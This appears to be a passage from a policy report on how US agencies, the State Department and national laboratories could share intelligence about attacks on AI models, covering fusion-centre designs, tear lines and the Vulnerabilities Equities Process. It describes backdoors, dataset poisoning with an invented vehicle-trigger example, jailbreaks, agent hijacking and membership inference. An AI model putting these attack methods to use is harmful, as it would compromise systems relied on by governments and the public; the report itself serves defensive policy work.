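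None of the members named in the two press reports works for CISA, an odd omission from a group that has to study cybersecurity. CISA receives vulnerability reports, helps to defend civilian agencies and, with its allies abroad, has issued much of the public guidance on attacks against models. The force is due to work with Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, so the agency may still contribute, but its staff would be answering questions they had not helped to choose. The named members also include no serving State Department official or laboratory scientist.

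Critics in Congress worried more about the force's lack of power. Representative Lori Trahan argued that it had no lasting strategy backed by legislation, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. The outcome depends largely on whether Trump and Congress act on the report.

### The proposed AI information-sharing centre

The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 dealt more directly with sharing information about threats to AI. It recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which Homeland Security would lead with help from CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. Organisations in one sector, such as banking, use an ISAC to warn each other about threats. The AI-ISAC would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors.

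The plan was only a recommendation. Neither of the June 2026 directives mentions the centre or gives it money, staff or an opening date. Gold Eagle has since taken on some of the coordination with infrastructure companies, but that work deals with software flaws.

Existing ISACs could arguably share information on attacks against machine learning systems without a new centre. They already have members, confidentiality rules and contacts who trust each other. If someone deceived a bank's fraud-detection model, the bank would normally tell the financial sector's centre. With a second centre, the bank would report the attack twice, and it might be unclear who should respond. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at Homeland Security, made a similar objection to Gold Eagle, questioning the need for a separate clearinghouse instead of more resources for existing arrangements.

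The case for a separate centre is that attacks on models can cross sectors. A bank and a hospital may use the same language model, and an attack on one could work on the other, but their ISACs might each see only a single unexplained incident. A small team of AI specialists serving all the existing centres could spot the connection without asking companies to join another organisation. The team would need a contact at the State Department to help a consulate as well, but the 2025 proposal did not name the department as a partner.

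### Who is included

The table shows which bodies each instrument names. A national laboratory may take part through the Energy Department, but its machine learning researchers might not see the information the department receives.

| Instrument | Legal force | Intelligence agencies | State Department | National laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11: partnerships with companies | Order to agencies; voluntary for companies | DNI and NSA | Not named | Through the Energy Department |
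| NSPM-11: data and model exchanges | Order to agencies | DNI and NSA | Not named | Through the Energy Department |
| NSPM-11: joint security strategy | Order to agencies | DNI and NSA | Not named | Through the Energy Department, which the authors must coordinate with |
| NSPM-11: standard test methods | Order to agencies | DNI and NSA | Not named | Not named |
| NSPM-11: sharing findings with allies | Order to write a strategy, with no deadline | DNI supplies the findings | Leads | Not named |
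| Executive Order 14409: Gold Eagle | Order to the Treasury; voluntary for companies | NSA consulted; DNI not named | Not named | Not named |
| Executive Order 14409: early access to models | Order to design a voluntary scheme | NSA helps design it and decides which models qualify | Not named | Not named |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advice to the president | DNI chairs | No serving official among the named members | Nobody among the named members |
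| AI-ISAC | Recommendation | Not named | Not named | Not named |

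## How could a standing liaison be structured?

None of the American arrangements of 2026 publicly brings together the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the national laboratories to share what they know about attacks on models. They would need a liaison, a standing arrangement with named people, rules and channels. Governments could set one up as a research working group, a testing hub, a fusion centre (an office where staff from several bodies combine their information into one assessment), an exchange of liaison officers or a joint laboratory.

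The entries below are estimates, based partly on how comparable bodies work. The times in particular would depend on staffing and on how secret the information was.

| Design | Who takes part | Clearance | Who approves release | Time to warn a ministry | How a foreign partner joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research working group | Scientists and research managers | None for most work | Each member's employer | Weeks to months | Attends meetings and co-writes papers |
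| Testing hub | Testers, laboratory scientists, and offices that submit models | None for ordinary models; secret or higher for classified test data | The hub's director and the model's owner | Days to weeks | Runs the same tests on its own computers |
| Fusion centre | Analysts on loan from every member | Top secret for everyone | The body that produced each report | Hours inside the centre, days or weeks outside it | Links its own centre to this one |
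| Liaison officers | One officer from each body inside each of the others | The host's usual level | The host | Hours to days | Sends an officer of its own |
| Joint laboratory | Researchers from government and universities | None on open projects, high on closed ones | All partners in the project | Months for a new finding | Sends researchers to joint projects |

### A suspect model in each design

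In the invented visa example, a laboratory's test flags a model that a foreign ministry wants to buy. With the flag alone, the chance of a backdoor is 15%. An intelligence agency's secret report about the supplier raises this to 82%, and an embassy's knowledge of who labelled the training data raises it to 93%. The ministry is due to sign the contract in 30 days.

In a working group like the one American defence and intelligence bodies had formed by 2020, the laboratory's scientist would describe the flag at the next meeting, probably without naming the supplier. A scientist from the agency might suggest a better test. The case would then stall, because the agency's analysts of foreign services hold the report on the supplier, and the agency's researchers may never have read it. If the group met every 90 days, it would have only a one in three chance of meeting before the ministry signed.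 A working group is better suited to slower tasks, such as getting every laboratory to report both error rates of its tests.

A testing hub would receive the model itself. Its staff would run the laboratory's test, ask a second laboratory to try a different detector, and send the ministry the result. The White House asked for something similar in NSPM-11, which gave officials 90 days to write a computing plan that should include an AI "test range" for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. Sandia is already developing simulated energy infrastructure for testing AI systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. Testers could use a simulated visa office to see which forged documents a backdoored model would accept.

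Once the hub had its result, it could tell the ministry only that about one flagged model in seven has a backdoor, and the ministry might well sign. The agency's analysts would not know that the hub had the model, so the hub could send a cleared analyst a weekly list of the suppliers whose models it was testing. The analyst could reply "look harder at this one", which would reveal little about the source.

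A fusion centre would handle the case in these steps:

1. The laboratory's representative enters the flag in the centre's database.
2. A search for the supplier's name finds the agency's report, and the analysts raise their estimate of the probability of a backdoor.
3. The ministry's representative asks the embassy about the supplier, and the answer raises the estimate again.
4. The centre's director decides to warn the ministry's purchasing officer, who has no clearance.
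5. The agency that wrote the report approves wording that the purchasing officer may read.

The first four steps might take a day or two. The case is most likely to stall at the fifth, unless the agency has already written a tear line, a part of a classified report that it can release at a lower classification without exposing the source. A tear line reading "Do not sign until a second laboratory has tested this model" would give the purchasing officer enough to act on, although the supplier would want a reason for the delay. The steps also depend on the centre having laboratory staff to enter the flag and ministry staff who think to ask the embassy.

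Exchanged liaison officers might settle the case in two conversations. The agency's officer at the laboratory would hear about the flag, look up the supplier on a secure terminal and advise the head of testing, who has a clearance, to take the flag seriously. The ministry's officer there would then ask the purchasing office to wait. The case would stall if an officer was on leave or never met the researchers who test models, which may happen when the officer is posted to a laboratory's intelligence office.

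This design also becomes expensive as more bodies join. If each of n bodies sends an officer to every other, they need n(n − 1) officers in total. Three bodies need 6, but NSA, the State Department and the ten laboratories in TRAINS would need 132. Those 12 bodies could instead each send one person to a central office.

A joint laboratory like Britain's LASR could examine the model most thoroughly. If its researchers found the trigger, nobody would have to estimate a probability. But they might need months, and the ministry would have signed by then. The laboratory could keep a few people free for urgent requests, though this would leave fewer for research. The agency might also refuse to bring its report into a building with university staff.

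Suppose an allied government's migration agency already uses the same model. A working group could describe the attack method to the ally's scientists at once, and a testing hub could send them the detector without the model. A fusion centre would probably have to ask the agency that wrote the report again, because permission to warn a ministry at home does not cover another government. An ally's liaison officer could get an answer the same day, but could pass on only what the host allowed.

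A testing hub with one liaison officer from an intelligence agency and one from the foreign ministry would probably be the best value. The hub would have the model and the test result, and the officers could supply information it lacks. This would cost two salaries and some secure equipment. It would work less well for attacks too secret to disclose to the officers.

### Hersman's AI threat fusion centre

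In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a much larger body. The paper begins with a dispute over a jailbreak. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the government had acted over a narrow jailbreak that did not work universally. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

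Hersman blames the lack of standard procedures and of facts both sides accepted. Testers can measure how narrow a jailbreak is by trying it on many kinds of forbidden request, so a shared record of such tests might have shortened the dispute.

Her AI Threat Fusion Center would have these functions:

- exchange classified threat data and companies' sensitive data every day, and control who receives them
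- write risk assessments that combine technical findings with intelligence
- test the most advanced models using classified information
- receive companies' reports of malicious or high-risk behaviour
- judge whether the release of particular scientific data would help an attacker
- pass on warnings in a crisis

The centre would start with biological risks and give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hersman thinks information sharing on computer attacks is already better developed. The part of her plan closest to adversarial machine learning is a requirement to check whether models, and the classifiers that protect them, can be manipulated.

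Hersman leaves open who would host the centre and lists choosing a "primary residence" among the first tasks. Her legal model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together staff from different agencies and has rules for protecting information about Americans. She names NSA (for technical intelligence), the CIA (for analysis), CAISI and the leading AI companies as members. An exchange of seats would connect the centre to the Pentagon. She does not name the State Department or the national laboratories.

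A small core of people would have full clearances, and others would get one-time briefings on particular secrets. The companies would help govern the centre, which would do no spying or law enforcement. For work with allies, she prefers a network to a jointly run centre, which she expects would take too long to negotiate. The network would build on CAISI's relationship with Britain's AI Security Institute and could later include the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada and New Zealand).

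Her article gives no cost estimate. She suggests that companies and the government share the expense, partly by lending staff. *The Case for the Creation of an AI Threat Fusion Center*, a podcast episode by Hersman and Wiley (2026), presents the upfront cost as worthwhile in the long run.

Two other figures give a rough idea of the cost. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on its 2025 reorganisation estimates that cutting back a centre for cyber intelligence would save $10 million a year, enough to pay for 40 people at an assumed $250,000 each. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls on Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Hersman's centre would need classified computers large enough to test advanced models as well as staff, so its cost could be much closer to $84 million.

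### Three other proposals for a hub

Rosen and Covino want the White House to make an existing office, ODNI, the "federal fusion point" for information on AI risks, in partnership with CAISI. ODNI would collect classified intelligence, and CAISI would contribute what it learns from companies and outside testers. ODNI would then send warnings to CISA, other agencies that defend networks, companies, and each federal agency's chief AI officer.

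The last of these recipients matters most for a foreign ministry, because the State Department's chief AI officer is more likely than its intelligence bureau to know which models consulates use. But this plan mainly sends information outwards, and a consulate that noticed a suspicious series of wrong matches would also need a way to report it. The memo gives the national laboratories a separate role, working with companies to protect critical infrastructure.

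*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends putting technical experts in charge by having CAISI lead the agencies on AI risks. The National Security Council and the White House science office would run a working group on AI and national security alongside CAISI. The secretaries of state and energy belong to the council, so this group could include the foreign ministry and the laboratories' parent department. The group would probably be too senior to deal with one suspect model, but it could order the offices below it to cooperate.

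Egan and colleagues also want regular exercises and a review after each serious incident. They want the government to prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing in case companies' voluntary reports prove inadequate.

*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, receive sensitive reports and pass them on. For example, if an outside tester found that a model had become better at hacking, the coordinating office would tell Homeland Security. The office could use the same route to tell the State Department about a backdoor that Sandia found in a model used by consulates.

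CSET also describes an existing basis for a testing hub. Under a 2024 memorandum between the Commerce and Energy departments, CAISI and the national laboratories have used classified datasets to evaluate chemical and biological risks from AI models. They could probably use similar procedures to test a model for a secret trigger without telling the model's owner what the trigger was.

| Proposal | Hub | Main exchange | State Department | National laboratories |
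|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hersman | New centre, host undecided | Intelligence agencies with companies | Not named | Not named |
| Rosen and Covino | ODNI, with CAISI | ODNI to agencies and companies | Receives warnings through its chief AI officer | Separate work with companies |
| Egan and colleagues | CAISI, with a White House working group | Companies to government, and between agencies | Could join through the National Security Council | Could join through the Energy Department |
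| CSET | CAISI or the export control office | Companies and testers to agencies | Could receive reports | Classified tests with CAISI |

All four proposals mainly concern the government's dealings with companies, so some of their hardest problems don't arise when only public bodies take part. Two government offices can compare findings without risking an antitrust case, and neither needs liability relief from Congress before admitting that a model failed. They also don't have to find secure rooms for engineers who are foreign citizens, unless they invite an ally.

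Many of Hersman's mechanisms would be just as useful between public bodies. Tear lines, one-time briefings and exchanged seats would have helped with the suspect model. Reducing secrecy automatically after a fixed time would suit reports on models, because owners retrain or replace the models so often. Her firewall against using shared information for punishment may also be important. A consular manager who reports that applicants have fooled a new system may expect trouble from auditors, and the supplier may fear losing its contract under NSPM-11. Both would probably report more if the information could go only to people fixing the problem.

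Her priorities carry over less well. A centre that begins with biological weapons could take a long time to assign an analyst to a report about a face-recognition network at a border.

### The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center

ODNI has already had a fusion centre for a related subject, the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC). Its job was to combine what the agencies knew about threats to computer systems and pass it to the people defending them. Tonya Ugoretz, then its director, said CTIIC had attributed the WannaCry ransomware attack to North Korea by combining intelligence with companies' data, according to CIO Dive. The visa example requires something similar, though Ugoretz was describing her own centre's success.

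*Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes two of CTIIC's more routine programmes. In Sentinel Horizon, CTIIC negotiated a single contract for commercial threat reports on behalf of all federal agencies. Through the Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative (CI3), which Rosen and Covino want ODNI to copy for AI, it gave monthly classified briefings to companies that run critical infrastructure.

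A liaison on attacks against models could borrow from both. Agencies could buy backdoor detectors through one contract, so the supplier would have to explain its error rates only once. Monthly briefings would be useful for describing new attack methods, but too slow for the suspect model. A report that arrived on a random day would wait about 15 days on average for the next briefing, half the time the ministry had before signing.

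In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation that cut CTIIC back and moved its core functions to the National Intelligence Council and the Mission Integration directorate, both also in ODNI. ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees when she took office that February and would have about 1,300 afterwards, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Cutting CTIIC back was meant to save $10 million a year, less than 2% of the $700 million that the whole plan was meant to save.

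ODNI called CTIIC "redundant" because the National Intelligence Council already monitored intelligence on cyber threats and because many other offices coordinated cyber issues. The first reason applies more to analysis than to distribution, since the council can write an excellent assessment that never reaches the engineer who needs it. The second is more persuasive, because every additional coordinating office gives agencies another place to report. But ODNI did not compare CTIIC's programmes with those of the other offices, so it is hard to judge how much work they duplicated.

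The opposing evidence is mostly testimony. Officials told Defense One (2025) that CTIIC was critical for sharing cyber information within the US government and with other governments. The Cipher Brief expected ODNI to at least scale back CTIIC's programmes. These sources knew the work or opposed the cuts, and they give no figures for attacks that CTIIC helped to stop. CTIIC's record shows that a fusion centre can produce a joint assessment and regular briefings, but not whether they were worth the money.

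A liaison based on a director's order and a few personal relationships could disappear as quickly as CTIIC did. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to study cyber defence, recommended putting CTIIC into law. Congress increased CTIIC's funding but never passed the law, so it had fewer ways to resist Gabbard's plan to close the centre. Three of CTIIC's most senior leaders had left earlier in 2025.

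### Would a new centre duplicate existing ones?

Critics could repeat ODNI's argument against CTIIC. NSA's AI Security Center already exchanges threat information with companies and laboratories, TRAINS tests models, and Gold Eagle receives reports of software flaws. A new centre would compete with them for the same small group of specialists, and a laboratory that found a backdoor would have to report it to one more office.

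Supporters of a new centre can point out that, according to published membership lists, no existing American body includes an intelligence agency, the State Department and the national laboratories together. TRAINS comes closest, but the State Department has no confirmed seat on it.

However, the gap in American membership is a much weaker reason to build a new body than to add people to an existing one, for which it is a good reason. The National Intelligence Council can already ask the State and Energy departments' intelligence offices for information, although it might still not reach the people who run visa systems or test models. Britain's LASR also brings together the Foreign Office, GCHQ and a defence laboratory in a research partnership, without calling it a fusion centre.

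Whether a separate centre is worthwhile should depend on the number of cases. If each case took ten staff-days and a month had 20 working days, two cases a month would occupy one person, and 40 would occupy 20 people. The agencies have not said publicly how often a case needs information from all three kinds of body. They could find out cheaply by adding a State Department officer to TRAINS and counting the cases for a year.

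Congress seems to prefer strengthening existing bodies. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would put NSA's AI Security Center into law, expand its role, and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. The bill would give the centre the legal protection CTIIC lacked. But the centre is mainly responsible for classified and military systems, so it might still neglect a consulate's visa model unless Congress widened its responsibilities.

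ODNI has the best view across the agencies, but its future as a host is less secure. CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence* reports that ODNI's current director, Jay Clayton, told senators he wanted to focus on sharing cyber threat information, while some Republicans were trying to make his office much smaller. CAISI would be the natural host for testing, but it would need secure facilities and intelligence staff to do the liaison's other work.

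The administration is willing to create new centres for some purposes. *Trump administration announces threat disruption center to combat cybercrime* (Athrappully, 2026) describes one for fraud and sextortion, which opened in November 2026 as a unit of an existing coordination centre led by the Justice and Homeland Security departments. Americans had reported more than $20 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, so it was easy to explain whom the unit would help. Supporters of a centre for attacks on models have no comparable count of victims, but they could copy the approach of placing a small unit inside an office that already has staff and secure rooms.

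### What the agreement should contain

Whichever design they choose, the bodies need a written agreement that begins by defining its scope. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, argues in an issue brief that ongoing information sharing and other reporting channels carry different obligations, and that confusing them leads to poorly designed systems. A liaison agreement should therefore state that a warning between offices does not replace any legally required incident report.

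The forum's members have signed an agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and advances in what models can do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Vulnerabilities and threats would also suit an agreement among public bodies, since laboratories could flag vulnerabilities and agencies could report hostile plans as threats. The rest of that agreement could be short.

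| Term | Minimum content | Entry for the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | A named person and a deputy in each body | Head of testing, agency analyst, manager of the visa system |
| Record format | Type of attack, exact model version, test result with error rates, and source code | Possible backdoor (NISTAML.023), flagged by a test that catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% |
| Release rules | What recipients may pass on, to whom, and who decides the rest | The ministry may tell the embassy but not the supplier |
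| Time limits | Deadlines for acknowledging, answering and deciding on release | One, three and five working days |
| Feedback | What the recipient did and what it later learned | Purchase delayed; result of the second test |

The contacts should include someone who can stop a purchase or switch off a model, such as the manager of the visa system. The bodies should also work through an invented case together once or twice a year, as both Hersman and Egan et al. recommend. They would then find out if a deputy had changed jobs or a secure telephone did not work.

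Records could use the STIX format, with added fields for success rates, error rates and an arbitrary number that the agency assigns to each source. An analyst who saw matching numbers would know that the agency and the embassy had relied on the same informant. But someone who collected many records could work out how much the agency relies on one source.

The release rules will cause the most argument, because many intelligence reports are subject to originator control, which means the agency that produced a report must approve any further release. The parties could save time by approving a few standard instructions in advance, such as "delay the purchase", "test again" and "stop using this model". The agency would then need to clear only the choice of instruction instead of negotiating new wording for every case.

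Under the time limits in the table, the ministry would have a decision within nine working days even if each office used all its time. About half of the 30-day period would remain for a second test. If an agency missed a deadline, the case should go to a named senior official. Automatic release would be faster, but agencies might then keep their most sensitive reports out of the system. Each record should have an expiry date, after which the laboratory must confirm that the ministry still uses the same version of the model.

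Feedback is easy to leave out, because the sender has usually moved on by the time the outcome is known. But a laboratory needs it to interpret its own test. The figure of 15% for a flagged model assumes that 1% of all such models have backdoors. Suppose the laboratory learns the outcome of 20 flags and finds that 12 of the models really had backdoors. Putting 60% into the formula from the visa example gives:

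0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)) = 0.6, so p ≈ 0.077

Backdoors would then be nearly eight times as common as the laboratory had assumed. An estimate from 20 cases would be rough, but without feedback the laboratory would keep telling ministries that most of its flags were false alarms.

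## How do secrecy and the offensive value of attacks limit sharing?

A liaison's release rules would add to the rules American agencies already have for their secrets. Officials wrote the American rules largely with informants, intercepted messages and terrorist plots in mind, and the rules suit attacks on models less well. An agency may also want to keep an attack secret to use against a rival's model.

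### How a classified finding moves

Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an informant that a hostile service has poisoned a public dataset. The officer who writes the report classifies it as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage its exposure could cause. If the source is especially sensitive, the report also goes into a compartment, and only people on an access list may read it. A reader needs the right clearance and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information. A laboratory scientist with a top secret clearance may never see the report if nobody at the agency realises that it concerns their work.

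The officer then adds markings that control where the report may go. ORCON makes the report subject to originator control, even when the next reader is in another cleared office. NOFORN bars release to foreigners. RELIDO, which appears in an older edition of *ICD 710*, ODNI's directive on markings, leaves the decision on foreign release to a designated disclosure official, which can save time because the official doesn't have to go back to the report's author.

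Agencies can get around some of these limits with a tear line. The rules are in ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a directive from September 2012 that was still on the office's list of directives in April 2026. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The agency issues its report. If the report contains threat information and has the ORCON marking, it normally needs a tear line from the start.
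2. An intelligence office that needs more detail asks the agency's named contact, explaining who will read the new tear line and why. It may suggest wording, which the agency has to approve.
3. The agency generally answers within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to the United States.
4. If the agency refuses, it must give a reason. The office can appeal to the head of the agency, and agency heads can take unresolved cases to the Director of National Intelligence.
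5. If the tear line is for a foreign government, a separate policy on foreign disclosure also applies.

Finished assessments that combine many sources do not need a tear line, which is awkward for a fusion centre because they would be its main product. The directive also covers only intelligence agencies, so a researcher at Sandia or the manager of a visa system would have to ask through the Energy or State Department's intelligence office. A poisoned model at an allied ministry would probably not qualify for the 24-hour deadline.

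Agencies may leave information out of a tear line, including source details, compartmented information and counterintelligence. A foreign service's plan to sabotage a dataset could count as counterintelligence, in which case the agency could withhold much of the warning. However, ODNI requires an unclassified tear line for unevaluated reports of domestic threats if the reports identify a method of attack. It is debatable whether poisoning a dataset on a foreign server is a domestic threat.

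### An invented report and its tear line

Here is an invented report, which the agency has marked top secret, ORCON and NOFORN:

> A technician in the hostile service's image laboratory told us on 3 March that his team had bought three expired web domains. The domains hosted 1,200 pictures in StreetFleet, a public dataset of vehicle photographs, all labelled "bus". On 11 February the team replaced the pictures with photographs of trucks that have a green triangle on the rear door. The team expects models trained on them to mistake any truck with the triangle for a bus. The service plans to use this against cameras at embassy gates in July.

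The agency might release this tear line:

> A hostile actor may have replaced some photographs in StreetFleet since January. Models trained on recent copies may misclassify vehicles. Users should compare their copies with one downloaded before January. The source is potentially credible.

| In the report | In the tear line | What a laboratory loses |
|---|---|---|
| The technician and the date he spoke | "Potentially credible" | A way to tell whether another report has the same source |
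| 11 February | "Since January" | Little: it has more photographs to check |
| Three domains, 1,200 pictures | "Some photographs" | A list of what to delete |
| The green triangle | Nothing | A direct test of a finished model |
| Trucks taken for buses | "May misclassify vehicles" | The kind of error to look for |
| Embassy gates, July | Nothing | The deadline, and whom to warn |

Most of the cuts protect the technician. If only four people knew about the triangle, the hostile service would learn from a public warning about green triangles that one of the four had talked. The agency could send the State Department a separate tear line about embassy gates, since ODNI encourages agencies to tailor the wording to the recipient.

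A laboratory that trains its own models could still act on the tear line. Suppose StreetFleet lists 2 million photographs and the laboratory has a copy from December. It compares the files and finds that 40,000 have changed since then, mostly for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Only 3% of the changed files are poisoned. The laboratory can't tell which, but it can delete all 40,000 and retrain on the remaining 98% of the dataset without knowing the trigger.

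The tear line is much less useful if an embassy has bought a finished model from a supplier. The laboratory could ask whether the supplier used StreetFleet and run a general backdoor detector, though such detectors make errors. Someone who knew about the triangle could instead put one on a truck and see what the model does.

A hint about the trigger could help the laboratory find it, but would give anyone else with the model nearly as much as the trigger itself, because they could search for it too. If the tear line mentioned "a small coloured shape on the vehicle", the laboratory could try 10 shapes in 12 colours, 20 positions and 3 sizes, or 7,200 combinations. Testing each on 100 photographs would take 720,000 runs of the model, or two hours at 100 runs a second.

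### When the secret is also the test

An agency can warn people about many software flaws without describing them, but this rarely works for flaws in a model. Copies of a model can differ, so Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, expect that defenders will more often need a working attack to test how vulnerable their own copy is.

Lohn and Hoffman consider working attacks on models less risky to share than those on software, because attacks on models often fail outside the laboratory. They give the example of a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from an image classifier. The pattern fails if the classifier recognises the launcher in even one frame. If the pattern worked in 99% of frames and each frame were independent, the launcher's chance of staying hidden through ten seconds of video, or 300 frames, would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. Real frames resemble each other, so the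 true chance would be higher, but the attack would still be unreliable.

This reassurance is weaker for AI agents. Attacks that beat the most robust model in the Gray Swan contest often worked on the other models too, and an attacker may need to hijack an agent only once. Shared text that hijacks an agent is therefore closer to being a usable weapon than a shared paint pattern is.

An agency could keep the trigger secret and still help others by testing their models for them. A ministry or laboratory would send a suspect model to the agency, which would try the trigger on an isolated server and report only whether it worked. In TrojAI, by contrast, the detectors were sent to where the models were held. The agency would have to accept models only from offices it trusts, because a hostile service that submitted one through a friendly supplier could find out whether the agency had discovered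 its trigger.

The suspect model can itself be secret. Lohn (2020) warns in *Hacking AI* that a model trained on classified information may reveal it to anyone who can query the model. One method is membership inference, which works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. For example, a foreign analyst who obtains an American model could run it on two photographs of the same airfield. If the model is much more confident about one, that photograph was probably in the training data, which may reveal where an American satellite or agent was on a particular day.

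Designers can limit such leaks with a technique called differential privacy, though it usually makes the model less accurate. Adding or removing any one training example can then change the probability of any result by at most a factor of eᵏ, where the designer chooses k. With k = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so an analyst who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the photograph was in the training data could become at most 62% sure that it was. But the technique doesn't hide what many examples have in common. For example, if the model can recognise a new type of submarine, the agency evidently had pictures of it.

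An agency would probably give a model trained on classified pictures the same classification as the pictures, so only cleared testers could examine it. National laboratories have some cleared testers, but a foreign partner might not be allowed to help at all. The agency could send the partner a substitute model trained on public pictures. The partner could use it to study evasion, if attacks on the substitute also work on the original, but not to find a backdoor planted in the real training data.

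### Using an attack or defending against it

If an agency can deceive a rival's model, it has a reason to keep the method secret even when no informant is at risk, because the rival could retrain or replace the model if it learned of the weakness. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If 12 bodies each had a 2% chance of leaking the method in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%.

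Lohn sets out the arguments for using attacks against machine learning systems. They could make an enemy weapon misidentify its targets or send an enemy's driverless vehicles off course. An agency could also steal a rival's models and learn what data they contain. Fear of such attacks might discourage a rival from fielding a dangerous AI weapon.

His arguments for restraint start with the United States, which is among the countries with the most to gain from AI and so has the most to lose if governments routinely attack one another's models. It could encourage a norm against such attacks by holding back itself. Even if governments ignored the norm in war, they might agree not to attack civilian systems or critical infrastructure. Restraint might also help agencies recruit AI specialists who dislike offensive work.

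Lohn concludes that the benefits of offensive use often do not outweigh the drawbacks. He has good evidence that the attacks are easy, but he gives no example of one government's restraint changing another's behaviour, and he accepts that adversaries will make their own decisions. A norm against evasion would also be hard to enforce, because the victim may never know about the attack.

Offence and defence conflict more for some attacks than for others. According to Lohn, an altered picture that fools one image classifier has a good chance of fooling others, but forcing them all to make the same mistake is harder. A pattern that merely hides a vehicle from a rival's drone may therefore also hide vehicles from American cameras, and keeping it secret would leave the agency's own side exposed. A pattern that makes a drone mistake a tank for an ambulance may depend on details of that drone's model,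 so keeping it secret does less harm to other American offices.

Offence and defence also draw on the same people. Writing in The Cipher Brief in 2025, a former leader of the CIA's digital transformation called for more sharing of intelligence about adversaries' methods and urged organisations to develop offensive capabilities, meaning red-teams that use those methods to attack their own models. An attack that a red-team discovers on an American model may also work on a rival's, and the team's managers then have to decide which office to tell first.

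### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for its own use, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) recall that NSA's hackers wanted to tell vendors about some of the flaws they had found because the flaws were so dangerous. The current rules, in the U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

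The Equities Review Board makes the decisions. Its members come from ODNI, the CIA, the White House budget office and the departments of State, Energy, Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, Treasury and Commerce. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and runs the secretariat. So the State Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies already have a forum for discussing secret weaknesses. But the laboratories have no seats of their own, and the board decides what to do about individual flaws rather than sharing findings generally.

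A case goes through these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one working day.
3. Members with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object.
4. If someone objects, the agencies have seven more working days to settle the matter among themselves.
5. If they fail, the board decides, by vote if necessary. It normally meets once a month. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council's committees.
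6. If the decision is to disclose, someone tells the vendor, within seven working days if possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board has options besides full disclosure and full secrecy. It can publish advice on protecting systems without describing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, or tell American and allied government offices about it at a classified level. For a liaison on attacks against models, a classified warning may be the most valuable of these, because a ministry could protect itself while the agency kept the attack for its own use.

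Some flaws never reach the board for a decision, either because an agency learned of them under a partner agreement that restricts disclosure or because it is using them in a sensitive operation. The agency records these flaws internally and reports them to the board's chair. The exact categories of exemption are in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases they cover. An attack on a rival's model could easily fall under either exemption.

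### Does a model weakness fit the definitions?

The charter defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in an information system or its components, and it covers only those that are newly discovered and not publicly known. It excludes, among other things, misuse of a device's available features and the discovery that a device has no security features by design. The table applies these definitions to attacks on models. Its entries are interpretations, since the government has published no ruling on any of them.

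| Weakness | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image models in general can be fooled | No | Researchers have published this widely |
| A new disguise beats one border camera's model | Probably | The vendor does not know about it |
| A hostile service has secretly put a backdoor in a supplier's model | Probably | The supplier does not know about it |
| The supplier planted the backdoor | Probably not | A flaw counts as publicly known if the vendor is aware of it |
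| A jailbreak works on a chatbot | Doubtful | It may count as misuse of an available feature |
| Someone has poisoned a public dataset | Unclear | The data may not be a component of any system, and there may be no vendor |

Oddly, the rule leaves out backdoors planted by the supplier. It makes sense for ordinary software, because a vendor who knows about a flaw can fix it, but a supplier who planted a backdoor won't remove it, and the buyers need the warning.

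The charter also has no minimum success rate. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that a problem with a model, unlike most software flaws, must meet a statistical threshold to count as real. A disguise that beats a camera three times in 100 might be a weakness or ordinary error, and two agencies could reasonably disagree about whether to submit it.

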